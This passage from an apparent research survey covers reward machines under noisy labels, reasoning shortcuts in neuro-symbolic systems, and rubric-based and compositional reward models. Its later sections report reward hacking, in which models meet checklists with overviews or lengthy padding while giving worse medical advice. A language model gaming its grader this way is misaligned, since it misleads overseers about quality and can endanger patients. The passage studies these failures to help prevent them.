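Temporal dependency modelling, the method in the last row of the table, estimates the current stage directly from everything the agent has seen and done. In the gold mine, this meant counting only the first dig at each square. In the other worlds, Li and colleagues trained a separate network on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true stage at every step. From these examples, the network could learn that the agent does not wash dishes by waiting in a foyer.

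This method performed well in every environment and nearly matched an agent that was given the true labels. Recurrent agents with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. So explicit structure helped a lot here, even with unreliable symbols, once the system allowed for errors that repeat. However, the recurrent agents learned from reward alone, without the 2,000 labelled episodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. It also tests only whether agents can learn the task, not whether they keep the intended goal in new conditions.

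Independent updating has a flaw that better labels cannot always fix. In Li and colleagues' proof, a hidden fact is true or false for a whole episode, and each observation has an even chance of revealing which. If the fact is true, the machine moves to a second stage and stays there. After one uninformative observation, the agent should give that stage a probability of 50%. If the next observation reveals that the fact is false, the probability should drop to zero, but independent updating can't lower it because no arrow leads out of the second stage. Similarly, a robot that assigned a 50% probability to having gold could not lower it if an expert identified the lump as pyrite.

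The repair gives up some of the reusability that supports the case for compositional structure. A detector for "red light" can serve any formula that mentions red lights, but a network that estimates the stage of one particular machine has to be retrained for a different machine. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare to provide enough examples, and safety rules are often about rare events.

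General-purpose models could supply the reusable detectors. In the traffic-light task, GPT-4o labelled scenes nearly as well as a network trained on the true labels, without any training for the task. Current models are much more capable, but no model can identify the colour of a light that is behind the camera. Labelling each moment more accurately also doesn't show which errors are linked.

An agent can sometimes act to reduce the uncertainty. In a fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and the labels were least reliable at the maximum distance that counted as touching. All three methods learned the task, apparently because the car could drive closer.

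### Learning the machine from noisy labels

In these experiments, people wrote the reward machine. Prob-IRM, a system by Parac and colleagues, learns the machine even though its sensors make mistakes. People still decide which symbols exist and what each sensor should detect, so this is an easier problem than learning the concepts without supervision.

Even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt about whether a rare event has happened. The office has 108 squares and two coffee machines. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the squares, it would fire correctly 198 times at a coffee machine and wrongly 106 times elsewhere. So when it fires, the robot has about a 65% chance (198/304) of being at a coffee machine.

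Prob-IRM turns each uncertain history into several definite ones by sampling each symbol according to its probability. A logic-learning program then searches for a small reward machine that explains most of them. The program adds a penalty for each history the machine fails to explain and for each extra piece of the machine, so it can ignore an unlikely history if explaining it would take too many extra pieces. The system learns a new machine whenever the agent has an experience that the current one probably can't account for.

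Across a range of noise levels, agents using these learned machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones, and better than a recurrent network without a machine. This is encouraging for designers who can't write the machine themselves, but the method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, which Parac and colleagues consider reasonable if a person supervises the task. The second is that the probability of each symbol depends only on what its own sensor currently detects. A sensor that mistakes the same photocopier for a coffee machine on every visit would break the second assumption, as the repeated digs do in the gold mine.

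The tolerance for noise also creates a risk that the learner will drop a valid but rare event from the machine, because such an event looks much like a sensor error. This becomes more likely as the agent improves, since it then follows a few good routes and seldom meets anything else. Parac and colleagues counter this by generating extra examples from the current machine, so that the learner retains what the machine already contains. Those examples can't help with something the machine has never included, such as a forbidden square that the agent has stepped on only once or twice.

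## Correct logic over wrongly learned concepts

In most of the temporal-logic experiments, people gave the agent a labelling function that decided which symbols were true. A neuro-symbolic system usually has to learn that step. It combines a neural network, which recognizes concepts in raw input, with explicit rules that derive an answer from those concepts. People typically write the rules but label the training examples only with the final answers, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network can then learn what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts have the wrong meaning but still lead to the right answers.

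### Two wrong ways to read five digits

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) includes a task small enough to work through by hand. A network reads each image of a handwritten digit from 0 to 4 as a number in that range, and a rule adds two of these numbers. The training examples cover only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

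Suppose the network reads one image at a time and always reads the same digit the same way. The first sum forces it to read 0 correctly, and the second then forces it to read 1 correctly. If it reads 2 as some number a, the other sums require it to read 3 as 5 − a and 4 as 6 − a. All of these have to lie between 0 and 4, so a can only be 2, 3 or 4:

| 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 1 + 3 (new) |
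|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

There are 3,125 ways to assign one of five numbers to each of five digits. Three fit the training sums, but only one is correct. More images of the same four sums would not rule out the other two, but a single example of 1 + 3 = 4 would.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal definition. In DeepProbLog, one of the systems they study, the probability of an answer y for an input x under rules K is

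p(y | x; K) = Σ u(y | c) · p(c | x).

The sum runs over all combinations of concepts c. The network supplies p(c | x), the probability that the input shows that combination. The rules supply u(y | c), which in the addition task is 1 if the numbers in c add up to y and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the log-likelihood, the average of log p(y | x; K) over the training labels. A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution p(c | x) that maximizes this likelihood but differs from the distribution of the true concepts.

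Shortcuts differ from ordinary mistakes because they must achieve the highest possible likelihood, which leaves no training error to correct. A network that sometimes gets training sums wrong can still improve with more examples or better training.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the shortcuts that consistently replace one combination of concepts with another. Let g be a true combination, α(g) the network's reading of it, and β the answer that the rules give. The readings that fit are those for which

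β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. One of them is correct and the rest are shortcuts. The count depends on the rules, the training combinations and the readings the network can learn. The choice between probabilistic and fuzzy logic makes no difference to it, so a different way of computing with the same rules does not remove these shortcuts.

### Pedestrians and red lights

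The same thing can happen with a driving rule that says a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Either one is enough, so the network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. Even a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians doesn't prevent this, because this network and a correct one give the same answer in every case.

The confusion becomes dangerous when a task depends on the difference. Marconato and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example in which engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on because it is following correct rules exactly.

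*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, describes two further consequences. When the original car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light that isn't there. And if engineers prove that the car always stops for whatever its "pedestrian" concept detects, the proof may not cover actual pedestrians. The readable part of the system, which should help people find errors, can therefore mislead them.

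### How large the gap gets

Marconato and colleagues (2023) compared how well models predicted answers with how well they predicted concepts, on tasks where the correct answers and concepts were known. They used F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In one task, the systems learned to add handwritten digits from 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight pairs contained only even digits and eight only odd ones, so a network can read even digits as odd ones and still get every sum right. In the other task, DeepProbLog chose a car's actions based on real street scenes described by 21 yes-or-no concepts.

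| Task and system | Score for answers | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Digits, Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the digit task, the systems got most of the sums right but nearly every digit wrong. The result in the driving task is less clear, because even a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3 on the concepts. Much of the gap from 100 therefore comes from difficult images or poor labels. Shortcuts plausibly explain the 21 points between 39.4 and 60.5.

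### The remedies and their costs

#### Reading objects separately

The easiest remedy is to change the architecture so that the network reads one object at a time. A network that sees both digits of a sum at once can report them in the wrong order, because the order doesn't affect the total. Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on all possible pairs and kept 30 nearly optimal ones for each of the three systems. Between 83% and 100% of them had learned a shortcut, but none had when the same network read each digit separately.

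The task of saying whether two bits differ shows why this helps so much. If the network reads both bits together, 16 ways of reading them always give the right answer, and 15 of those are shortcuts. If it reads each bit separately, using the same rule for both, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

Separate reading works well when the input already comes in separate pieces. In a street scene, a person or a detector must first find the objects, and a detector can make errors. Separate reading also fails when the training combinations are too limited, as in the 16-pair digit task, where all the systems already read each digit separately.

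#### Redrawing the input

Designers can also train a second network to redraw the image from the concepts, and penalize the system when the drawing is wrong. This would eliminate both wrong readings in the five-digit task. One reading treats 2 and 4 as the same number, and the other treats 1 and 3 as the same number, so the concepts would not contain enough information to redraw the right digit.

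But it cannot detect when two concepts are swapped. If the system reads every 2 as a 4 and every 4 as a 2, each number still corresponds to one digit. In the 16-pair task, adding this penalty alone left the concept scores at 0.1 or below. Street scenes are also much harder to redraw than digits.

#### Training on several tasks

A second task can eliminate readings that fit the first. If the system in the five-digit task also had to learn products, one wrong reading would give 2 × 4 = 9 and the other would give 2 × 3 = 4, both of which are false. When Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained systems on a few digit pairs, the concept scores were about 0 for addition alone, 38 to 78 for multiplication alone, and 98 to 100 for both.

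Some second tasks leave shortcuts in place. In an example from Marconato and colleagues (2026), the training data contains 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the system must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second. It can still get both tasks right while reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Designers need labels for every task they add, and no efficient general method exists for finding tasks that remove all the shortcuts.

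#### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. Enough labels remove every shortcut, but in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. In the driving task, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by 3. In the digit task, labels alone did almost nothing for DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks. Combined with a penalty that encouraged the network to use all its concepts about equally often, they raised the concept scores to 88.0 and 98.6.

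Another version needs only a few labelled examples of each concept to use as prototypes, and the network classifies new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes. This can work as well as full labelling if the network's internal representations of the concepts form separate clusters. Large pretrained models could also supply labels. Marconato and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from 2025 that such models misidentified some basic visual concepts, though those models are well behind current ones. They also report that every remedy researchers had evaluated on the driving task left some shortcuts in place.

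#### Reporting uncertainty

When a shortcut can't be removed, a system can at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. BEARS trains several concept networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to assign concepts differently while still giving correct answers. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights, while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. If all the networks classify green lights the same way, their average is confident about green lights and uncertain about pedestrians and red lights.

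Most systems are confident even when they are wrong, partly because they assign each concept a separate probability. In the two-bit task, a suitably uncertain system given the input 1 and 0 would assign 50% to the correct reading and 50% to the reversed one. A system that gives each bit an independent 50% chance of being 1 also assigns 25% each to "both 1" and "both 0". Those readings produce the wrong answer, so training pushes the system to commit to one reading.

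BEARS does not remove the shortcuts, and it requires training several networks. But it shows people which concepts to distrust, and labelling the most uncertain concepts first reduces the number of labels needed.

### Checking the rules before training

Takemura and colleagues look for shortcuts in the rules before anyone trains a network. They trace shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways to rearrange the concept names without violating any training constraint.

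In one example, four digits must satisfy 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. No constraint links the two pairs, so a network can swap the digits within either pair, or swap one pair for the other. Eight one-to-one readings fit. Linking all the concepts doesn't guarantee a unique reading either. If a rota has morning, afternoon and night shifts, and the rules state only which shift follows which, swapping any two names breaks the rules, but moving all three names forward by one does not. A check that tries only swaps of two names would miss this shortcut.

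Takemura and colleagues therefore use a logic solver that searches for every alternative reading. If it finds one, their repair algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose one of the wrong readings.
2. Find a concept that it names incorrectly.
3. Add a constraint that fixes the correct name for that concept.
4. Run the solver again, and repeat until only the intended reading remains.

Each round removes at least one shortcut and never removes the intended reading, so there can't be more rounds than shortcuts, and there are often far fewer. In the five-digit task, fixing the name of 3 removes both shortcuts. With the two unlinked pairs, fixing two well-chosen names removes all seven shortcuts. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest repair, and no known method can check large sets of rules quickly in every case.

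The main analysis considers only one-to-one readings. It would classify the five-digit task as free of shortcuts, because both wrong readings assign the same number to two digits. The solver can also search without this restriction, and designers should probably do so unless something else in training prevents concepts from merging.

The repair also depends on someone who knows the correct names, so it reduces the labelling work but doesn't eliminate it. The solver examines only symbols, so it can't find errors in how a network responds to particular images. For example, a detector that recognizes pedestrians only at crossings could still pass the check.

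### When the system learns the rules too

Some systems learn both their concepts and their rules from the same examples. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies "joint reasoning shortcuts", in which the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but the training answers are right. (Renaming a concept isn't an error if the rules use the new name consistently.) Learning the rules allows many more shortcuts. For a task with a small range of digits, the paper counts 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

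In the main example, a system must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even). The system can replace each digit with 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for a new pair with an even digit followed by an odd one.

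Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on these pairs and tested it on the missing kind. They varied whether it received labels for the concepts and whether it received examples of the correct rule:

| Concept labels | Examples of the rule | Score on familiar kinds of pair | Score on the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99 | 1 |
| None | Full | 99 | 1 |
| Full | None | 97 | 40 |
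| Full | Full | 97 | 97 |

These are F1 scores for the answers. All the new pairs have an odd sum, and a model that guessed would have recognized about half of them. A score of 1 therefore suggests that the model consistently applied a wrong rule. Even with full labels for the concepts, the model could still learn a rule that failed on the new pairs.

Several remedies for ordinary shortcuts also worked less well here. Redrawing the input, encouraging even use of concepts and contrastive learning did not improve the accuracy of the concepts or the rules on the full version of the task. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, did stop the network from merging different digits into one concept. Writing the rules by hand therefore helps, even though correct rules don't guarantee correct concepts.

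### Whether good concepts bring good reasoning

Researchers in this field often assume that a system with well-grounded symbols will be able to recombine them. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) tested this with picture puzzles such as Sudoku. It compared a "grounding-only" model, which produced the whole solution in one step, with a model called iLTN, which revised its solution over many steps and received feedback on each. Both recognized about 95% of the digits they had trained on.

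| Test | Grounding-only model | iLTN |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with unfamiliar digits | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules added after training on Sudoku | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning | 4% | 36% |

So recognizing the symbols was not enough to solve new kinds of puzzle. Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective, but their experiment can't isolate the effect of the objective, because the grounding-only model also had no way to work in steps. That would handicap it on long puzzles however it was trained. The tests were also small, with 50 puzzles for the unfamiliar digits.

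A third model had the same step-by-step design as iLTN but received perfect symbols instead of images. On average, it solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full iLTN. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain images made the full model's reasoning more robust. They also take this result as evidence that grounding is necessary, but that doesn't follow, because the third model's symbols were already correct.

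Both models almost never identified the unfamiliar digits correctly, yet iLTN solved most of the puzzles. Its network placed the new digits in separate clusters, so iLTN could apply the rule that all digits in a row must differ without identifying them. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, and it would fail if a puzzle required adding those digits.

### The resemblance to a wrong goal

These papers study concepts, so the link to goal misgeneralization is an inference. The two problems have a very similar structure, since in both a correct training signal fits more than one solution. Adding 1 + 3 to the digit task has the same effect as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels.

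But a system that misreads digits has a wrong concept, which becomes a wrong goal only if an agent pursues something defined by it. Marconato and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent. It has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava, and it learns what the symbols for these objects mean from a reward based on its progress through the task. Because it may visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order, it can swap their symbols without losing reward. The swap does no harm in this task, but it can when the agent reuses the symbols in other tasks.

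If someone then told this agent to fetch only the gem, we would expect it to go efficiently to the pickaxe. That would be goal misgeneralization, probably even under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, because a few labelled gems should be enough to correct the agent. A person who read the instruction would find nothing wrong with it.

Explicit rules have one advantage over an end-to-end network here. With a fixed set of symbols, a program can list the possible exchanges between them, called shortcuts, before training begins. Marconato and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that does this for goals in temporal logic, and it found a very large number of shortcuts in the formulas that researchers commonly use. For the original CoinRun agent, a similar list would have to cover every goal that its network could learn from pixels, and nobody knows how to write one.

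## Reward models built from separate criteria

The reward in CoinRun came from a rule that the game could check exactly. Nobody can write such a rule for whether a piece of medical advice is good, so developers often train a second network, a reward model, to estimate it. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer y to a question x a score R(y|x) that predicts their choices:

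P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(R(y₁|x) − R(y₂|x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

RL then trains a language model to write answers with high scores. If the reward model has flaws, the language model can learn to exploit them. Building the score from separate, readable criteria may reduce these flaws, and it makes some of them easier to see.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Overoptimization occurs when training against an imperfect reward model passes the point where answers get worse even as their score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which avoided the expense of collecting human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. When they optimized a language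 model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Best-of-n sampling shows the pattern most simply. The language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then follows

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence.) α sets the initial gain and β the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into it. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. For RL the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model only had the effect of stopping earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods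 that have no separate reward model.

### Scoring named features

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, proposed a reward model that works in four steps:

1. Designers choose features of a good or bad answer, such as factual correctness, enough detail or excessive length. Go and colleagues chose 13 and also counted the answer's length.
2. A general-purpose language model rates each answer on each feature from 1 to 10.
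3. A program rescales the ratings so that every feature has the same average and spread in the training data.
4. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which answers people preferred.

If r(y|x) is the list of ratings and λ the list of weights, an answer's score is λ · r(y|x), and

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(λ · [r(y₁|x) − r(y₂|x)]).

The human comparisons determine only 14 numbers, and anyone can read them. One question in the data asks what things a person can create with Java. One answer explains that Java is a language for making applications that run on a computer, and the other is just "Robots". Five of the features compare as follows:

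| Feature | Weight | Explanation | "Robots" | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.42 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.00 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.93, so on these features alone the model gives the explanation a 72% chance of being the preferred answer. Nearly half of the difference comes from factuality. People can program robots in Java, so a reader might well question the factuality rating, which a single overall score would not have shown.

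To test for overoptimization, Go and colleagues followed the gold-and-proxy method, with up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. They calculated the rank correlation between the average gold and proxy scores as n grew, which is 1 if the two always rise together:

| Proxy | Assistant conversations | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Features rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
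| Standard reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The GPT-3.5 version chose from at most 16 answers, so it was under much less optimization pressure than the others. The Flan-T5 version is the fairer comparison with the standard model, because both used the same 3-billion-parameter network and chose from the same number of answers. The Flan-T5 version still has a large advantage.

It is less clear how much of this comes from splitting the score into parts. In a separate test on assistant conversations, Claude 2 compared a random answer with the one a reward model had ranked best of 16. It preferred the standard model's choice 59% of the time and the Flan-T5 feature model's choice 74% of the time. But a version that asked Flan-T5 only whether the answer was helpful reached 71%. Most of the gain therefore came from using a language model's general knowledge, and the remaining three points are within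 the margin of error. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset may have been too small for the standard model. The single-question version did not go through the overoptimization test, where the split might matter more.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned rewards as decision trees that people could read and debug. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each principle. The fitted weights showed that the human data favoured sycophantic answers, which a designer could correct by changing one weight.

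### Checklists written for each question

A fixed list of features has to suit every question. Much of the work since 2025 uses rubrics instead, which are checklists written for one question at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. A second language model, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. With c_j equal to 1 or 0 and a weight w_j for importance, the reward is

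Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

They also tried showing the grader the whole checklist and asking for one overall score, which worked better.

Models trained this way improved on unfamiliar material. In relative terms, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, than models trained on a grader's overall score without a rubric. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the skill carried over to a different format. Using one generic checklist for every question worked less well than using a checklist specific to each question.

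The reference answers account for part of the gain. In a comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on overall scores got 23.9%, or 31.7% if the grader could see a reference answer. A model trained on rubrics got 32.0% if the rubrics were written without reference answers and 35.9% if they were written with them. Rubrics therefore added about eight points without reference answers but only about four with them.

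Other studies found similar transfer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared several sources of automatic feedback. Only checklists improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, though a standard reward model scored much higher on one of them. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts and tested it on nine types of instruction from another benchmark. Its scores improved or stayed level on eight, and the largest gain was 4.5 points. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained models to avoid making things up. Rubrics improved their behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, but the reward needed an extra term for factual support to keep the models from becoming less grounded than they were before training.

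### Full marks for worse answers

In early checklist experiments, some models wrote an overview of the answer they were supposed to give, which met the checklist criteria without providing the answer itself. The researchers added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct response without unnecessary material.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of such failures: a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out. To detect grading errors, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

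Both graders made much the same errors. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required claim, or were merely on the right topic. The grader has the same role as a reward machine's labelling function, so its mistakes can make the score wrong even when the criterion is perfectly worded.

Better grading did not solve the second problem. In medicine, judges preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

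A plausible reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they trained each version only once.

### Two correct rewards with a bad sum

A rubric can also fail because of how it combines its criteria. Suppose a robot has to recharge without entering lava. Its charging reward is 10 points minus 1 for each step it takes, which correctly favours faster trips. Its lava reward is −4 for each lava square it enters, which correctly favours safe ones. In training there are three chargers:

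| Route | Charging reward | Lava reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near charger, 5 steps, no lava | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Charger across one lava square, 3 steps | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| Far charger, 9 steps, no lava | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot correctly goes to the near charger. If someone then removes that charger, the route with the highest remaining sum goes through the lava. Raising the penalty to 7 would fix this map, but an 11-step detour would outweigh that penalty too.

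*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this kind, using a reward that a program inferred from demonstrations. An agent following this reward reached a charging square safely on the original map, but went into lava after one charging square was removed.

They instead combine yes-or-no specifications, each of which gives a whole path 1 if it satisfies the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. "Both A and B" is the minimum of the two values, and "A or B" is the maximum. In the toy example, the lava route scores min(1, 0) = 0 and the route to the far charger scores min(1, 1) = 1 however long it is, so a shorter route can no longer make up for crossing lava.

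The researchers gave their program the rule "recharge and avoid lava" and five demonstrations that also followed an unstated rule. The program correctly identified the unstated rule, "do not recharge while wet", from 930 candidates. Joining the two rules with "and" required no weights, and the combined rule still has the right meaning when the map changes.

However, a specification treats all failures alike. If every charger lies behind lava, every route scores 0, and the specification gives no reason to prefer the least bad one. It also can't express that a shorter trip is better. Like temporal logic formulas, it depends on sensors that detect lava correctly.

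### The same problem in medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies much the same idea to rubrics. When a rubric's criteria are combined in a weighted sum, a model that misjudges whether a patient needs urgent care can recover the lost points by adding easy advice. A small model trained on such a sum replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case.

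The paper measures "coverage" with rubrics like those used in training, and "appropriateness" with physicians' criteria that played no part in it. A language model did the grading. The table compares several ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
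| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The weighted sum's incentive to name relevant items without discussing them was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The weighted sum would seem to have worked if judged only by coverage.

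This incentive changes when a group of criteria counts only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a model makes the right decision about urgent care 20% of the time, mentions fluids 90% of the time and lists warning signs 80% of the time. In a sum with equal weights, the same small improvement in any of the three raises the expected reward by the same amount. In an all-or-nothing group, if the three are independent, the increase is proportional to the chance that the answer meets the other two criteria. That chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the decision but only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the fluids.

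Strict logic does not seem essential, since one overall score and partial credit for each group both worked just as well. In all these methods, no criterion earns points entirely on its own. Putting every criterion into a single group had the same drawback as the yes-or-no specification. About two thirds of the batches of answers received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them.

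None of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained level. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can earn more reward by writing more. The change in appropriateness varied by subject. With the weighted sum, it fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons that remain unclear.

Williams found that sums, minimums, medians and products of the separate scores all produced equally good models. That test used a small, old model and asked a judge which answer was better overall, so it may have involved too little optimization to expose differences between these methods. More recent work generally supports moving away from fixed sums. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained on one class of criteria at a time and beat weighted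 sums on HealthBench at four model sizes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

### Parts that the reward model finds for itself

In all of these systems, a person or a language model writes the criteria. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied reward models that learn their own parts from ordinary comparisons. Such a model has several "experts", each of which scores the answer, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given question:

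r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) · r_k(x, y).

With conventional training, the router used all the experts almost equally, and the experts behaved much alike. The researchers kept the architecture but changed the training objective to favour using few experts per question, using all of them across the dataset, and having them disagree. On forum questions, they labelled each expert with the subject it handled most. With the new objective, an average of 84.8% of an expert's most typical questions belonged to its subject, compared with 60.8% under conventional training, but overall accuracy was two to three points lower.

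The separated experts were much easier to recombine. Wang and colleagues took models trained on general preferences and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of a new preference such as humour or scientific rigour. The separated version's accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10%, while the conventional version gained 9.57 points. When adapted to individual users, the separated version gained only 2.47 points, while the conventional version got slightly worse.

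This is good evidence that separate parts help a reward model represent new combinations of preferences, and a designer didn't have to specify the parts. Those preferences may still be bad, and the researchers warn that the same flexibility could let a model adapt to one user's wishes at the expense of safety constraints.

### A correct checklist and a wrong goal

The failures in these experiments come from a wrong reward, according to Langosco and colleagues' test. Better criteria, graders and ways of combining them can therefore help, but these improvements don't rule out goal misgeneralization.

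Suppose a medical rubric is perfect and the grader never makes a mistake, but every emergency in the training questions involves a child and every routine complaint involves an adult. A model that recommends an ambulance whenever the question mentions a child gets full marks, and so does a model that recognizes emergencies. The first model might respond to an adult's heart attack with fluent, well-organized advice about indigestion. Dividing the reward into twenty criteria would not distinguish the two models in training, but adding a few adult emergencies probably would. Mishra and colleagues' models that learned to pick option A were a real case of this kind.

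Separate criteria would make the error easier to diagnose. On the heart-attack question, the model would fail the criterion about urgent care and might pass most of the others, whereas a single overall score might only look a little low. But someone would first have to think to test an adult emergency. Also, none of these rubric studies deliberately tied a criterion to an irrelevant feature in training and then separated the two.

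## Language models trained on written principles and reasons

A rubric changes which answers score well, but the model learns only from the score. Developers can also put their principles, with or without reasons, into a language model's training text. The network is still end to end, because developers don't build a separate component for each rule. The explicit parts are in the description of the intended goal, which people write in ordinary sentences.

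When two goals fit every training example, a sentence that names the right one might determine which one a model learns. The CoinRun agent could not have used such a sentence, but a language model might, because it has already learned from other text how people use the words. Experiments since 2024 show that text can have this effect, but also that a little conflicting training can undo it.

### Deliberative alignment

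Much of this work starts from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Earlier methods such as Constitutional AI used written rules only to choose which answers to train on, so the model never saw the rules themselves. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the text of the rules and on reasoning about them:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model, which writes out a "chain of thought" before it answers, to be helpful, without any safety data.
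2. The researchers give the model requests together with the relevant safety rules. The model reasons about the rules and answers.
3. A second model, which can also see the rules, filters out poor responses.
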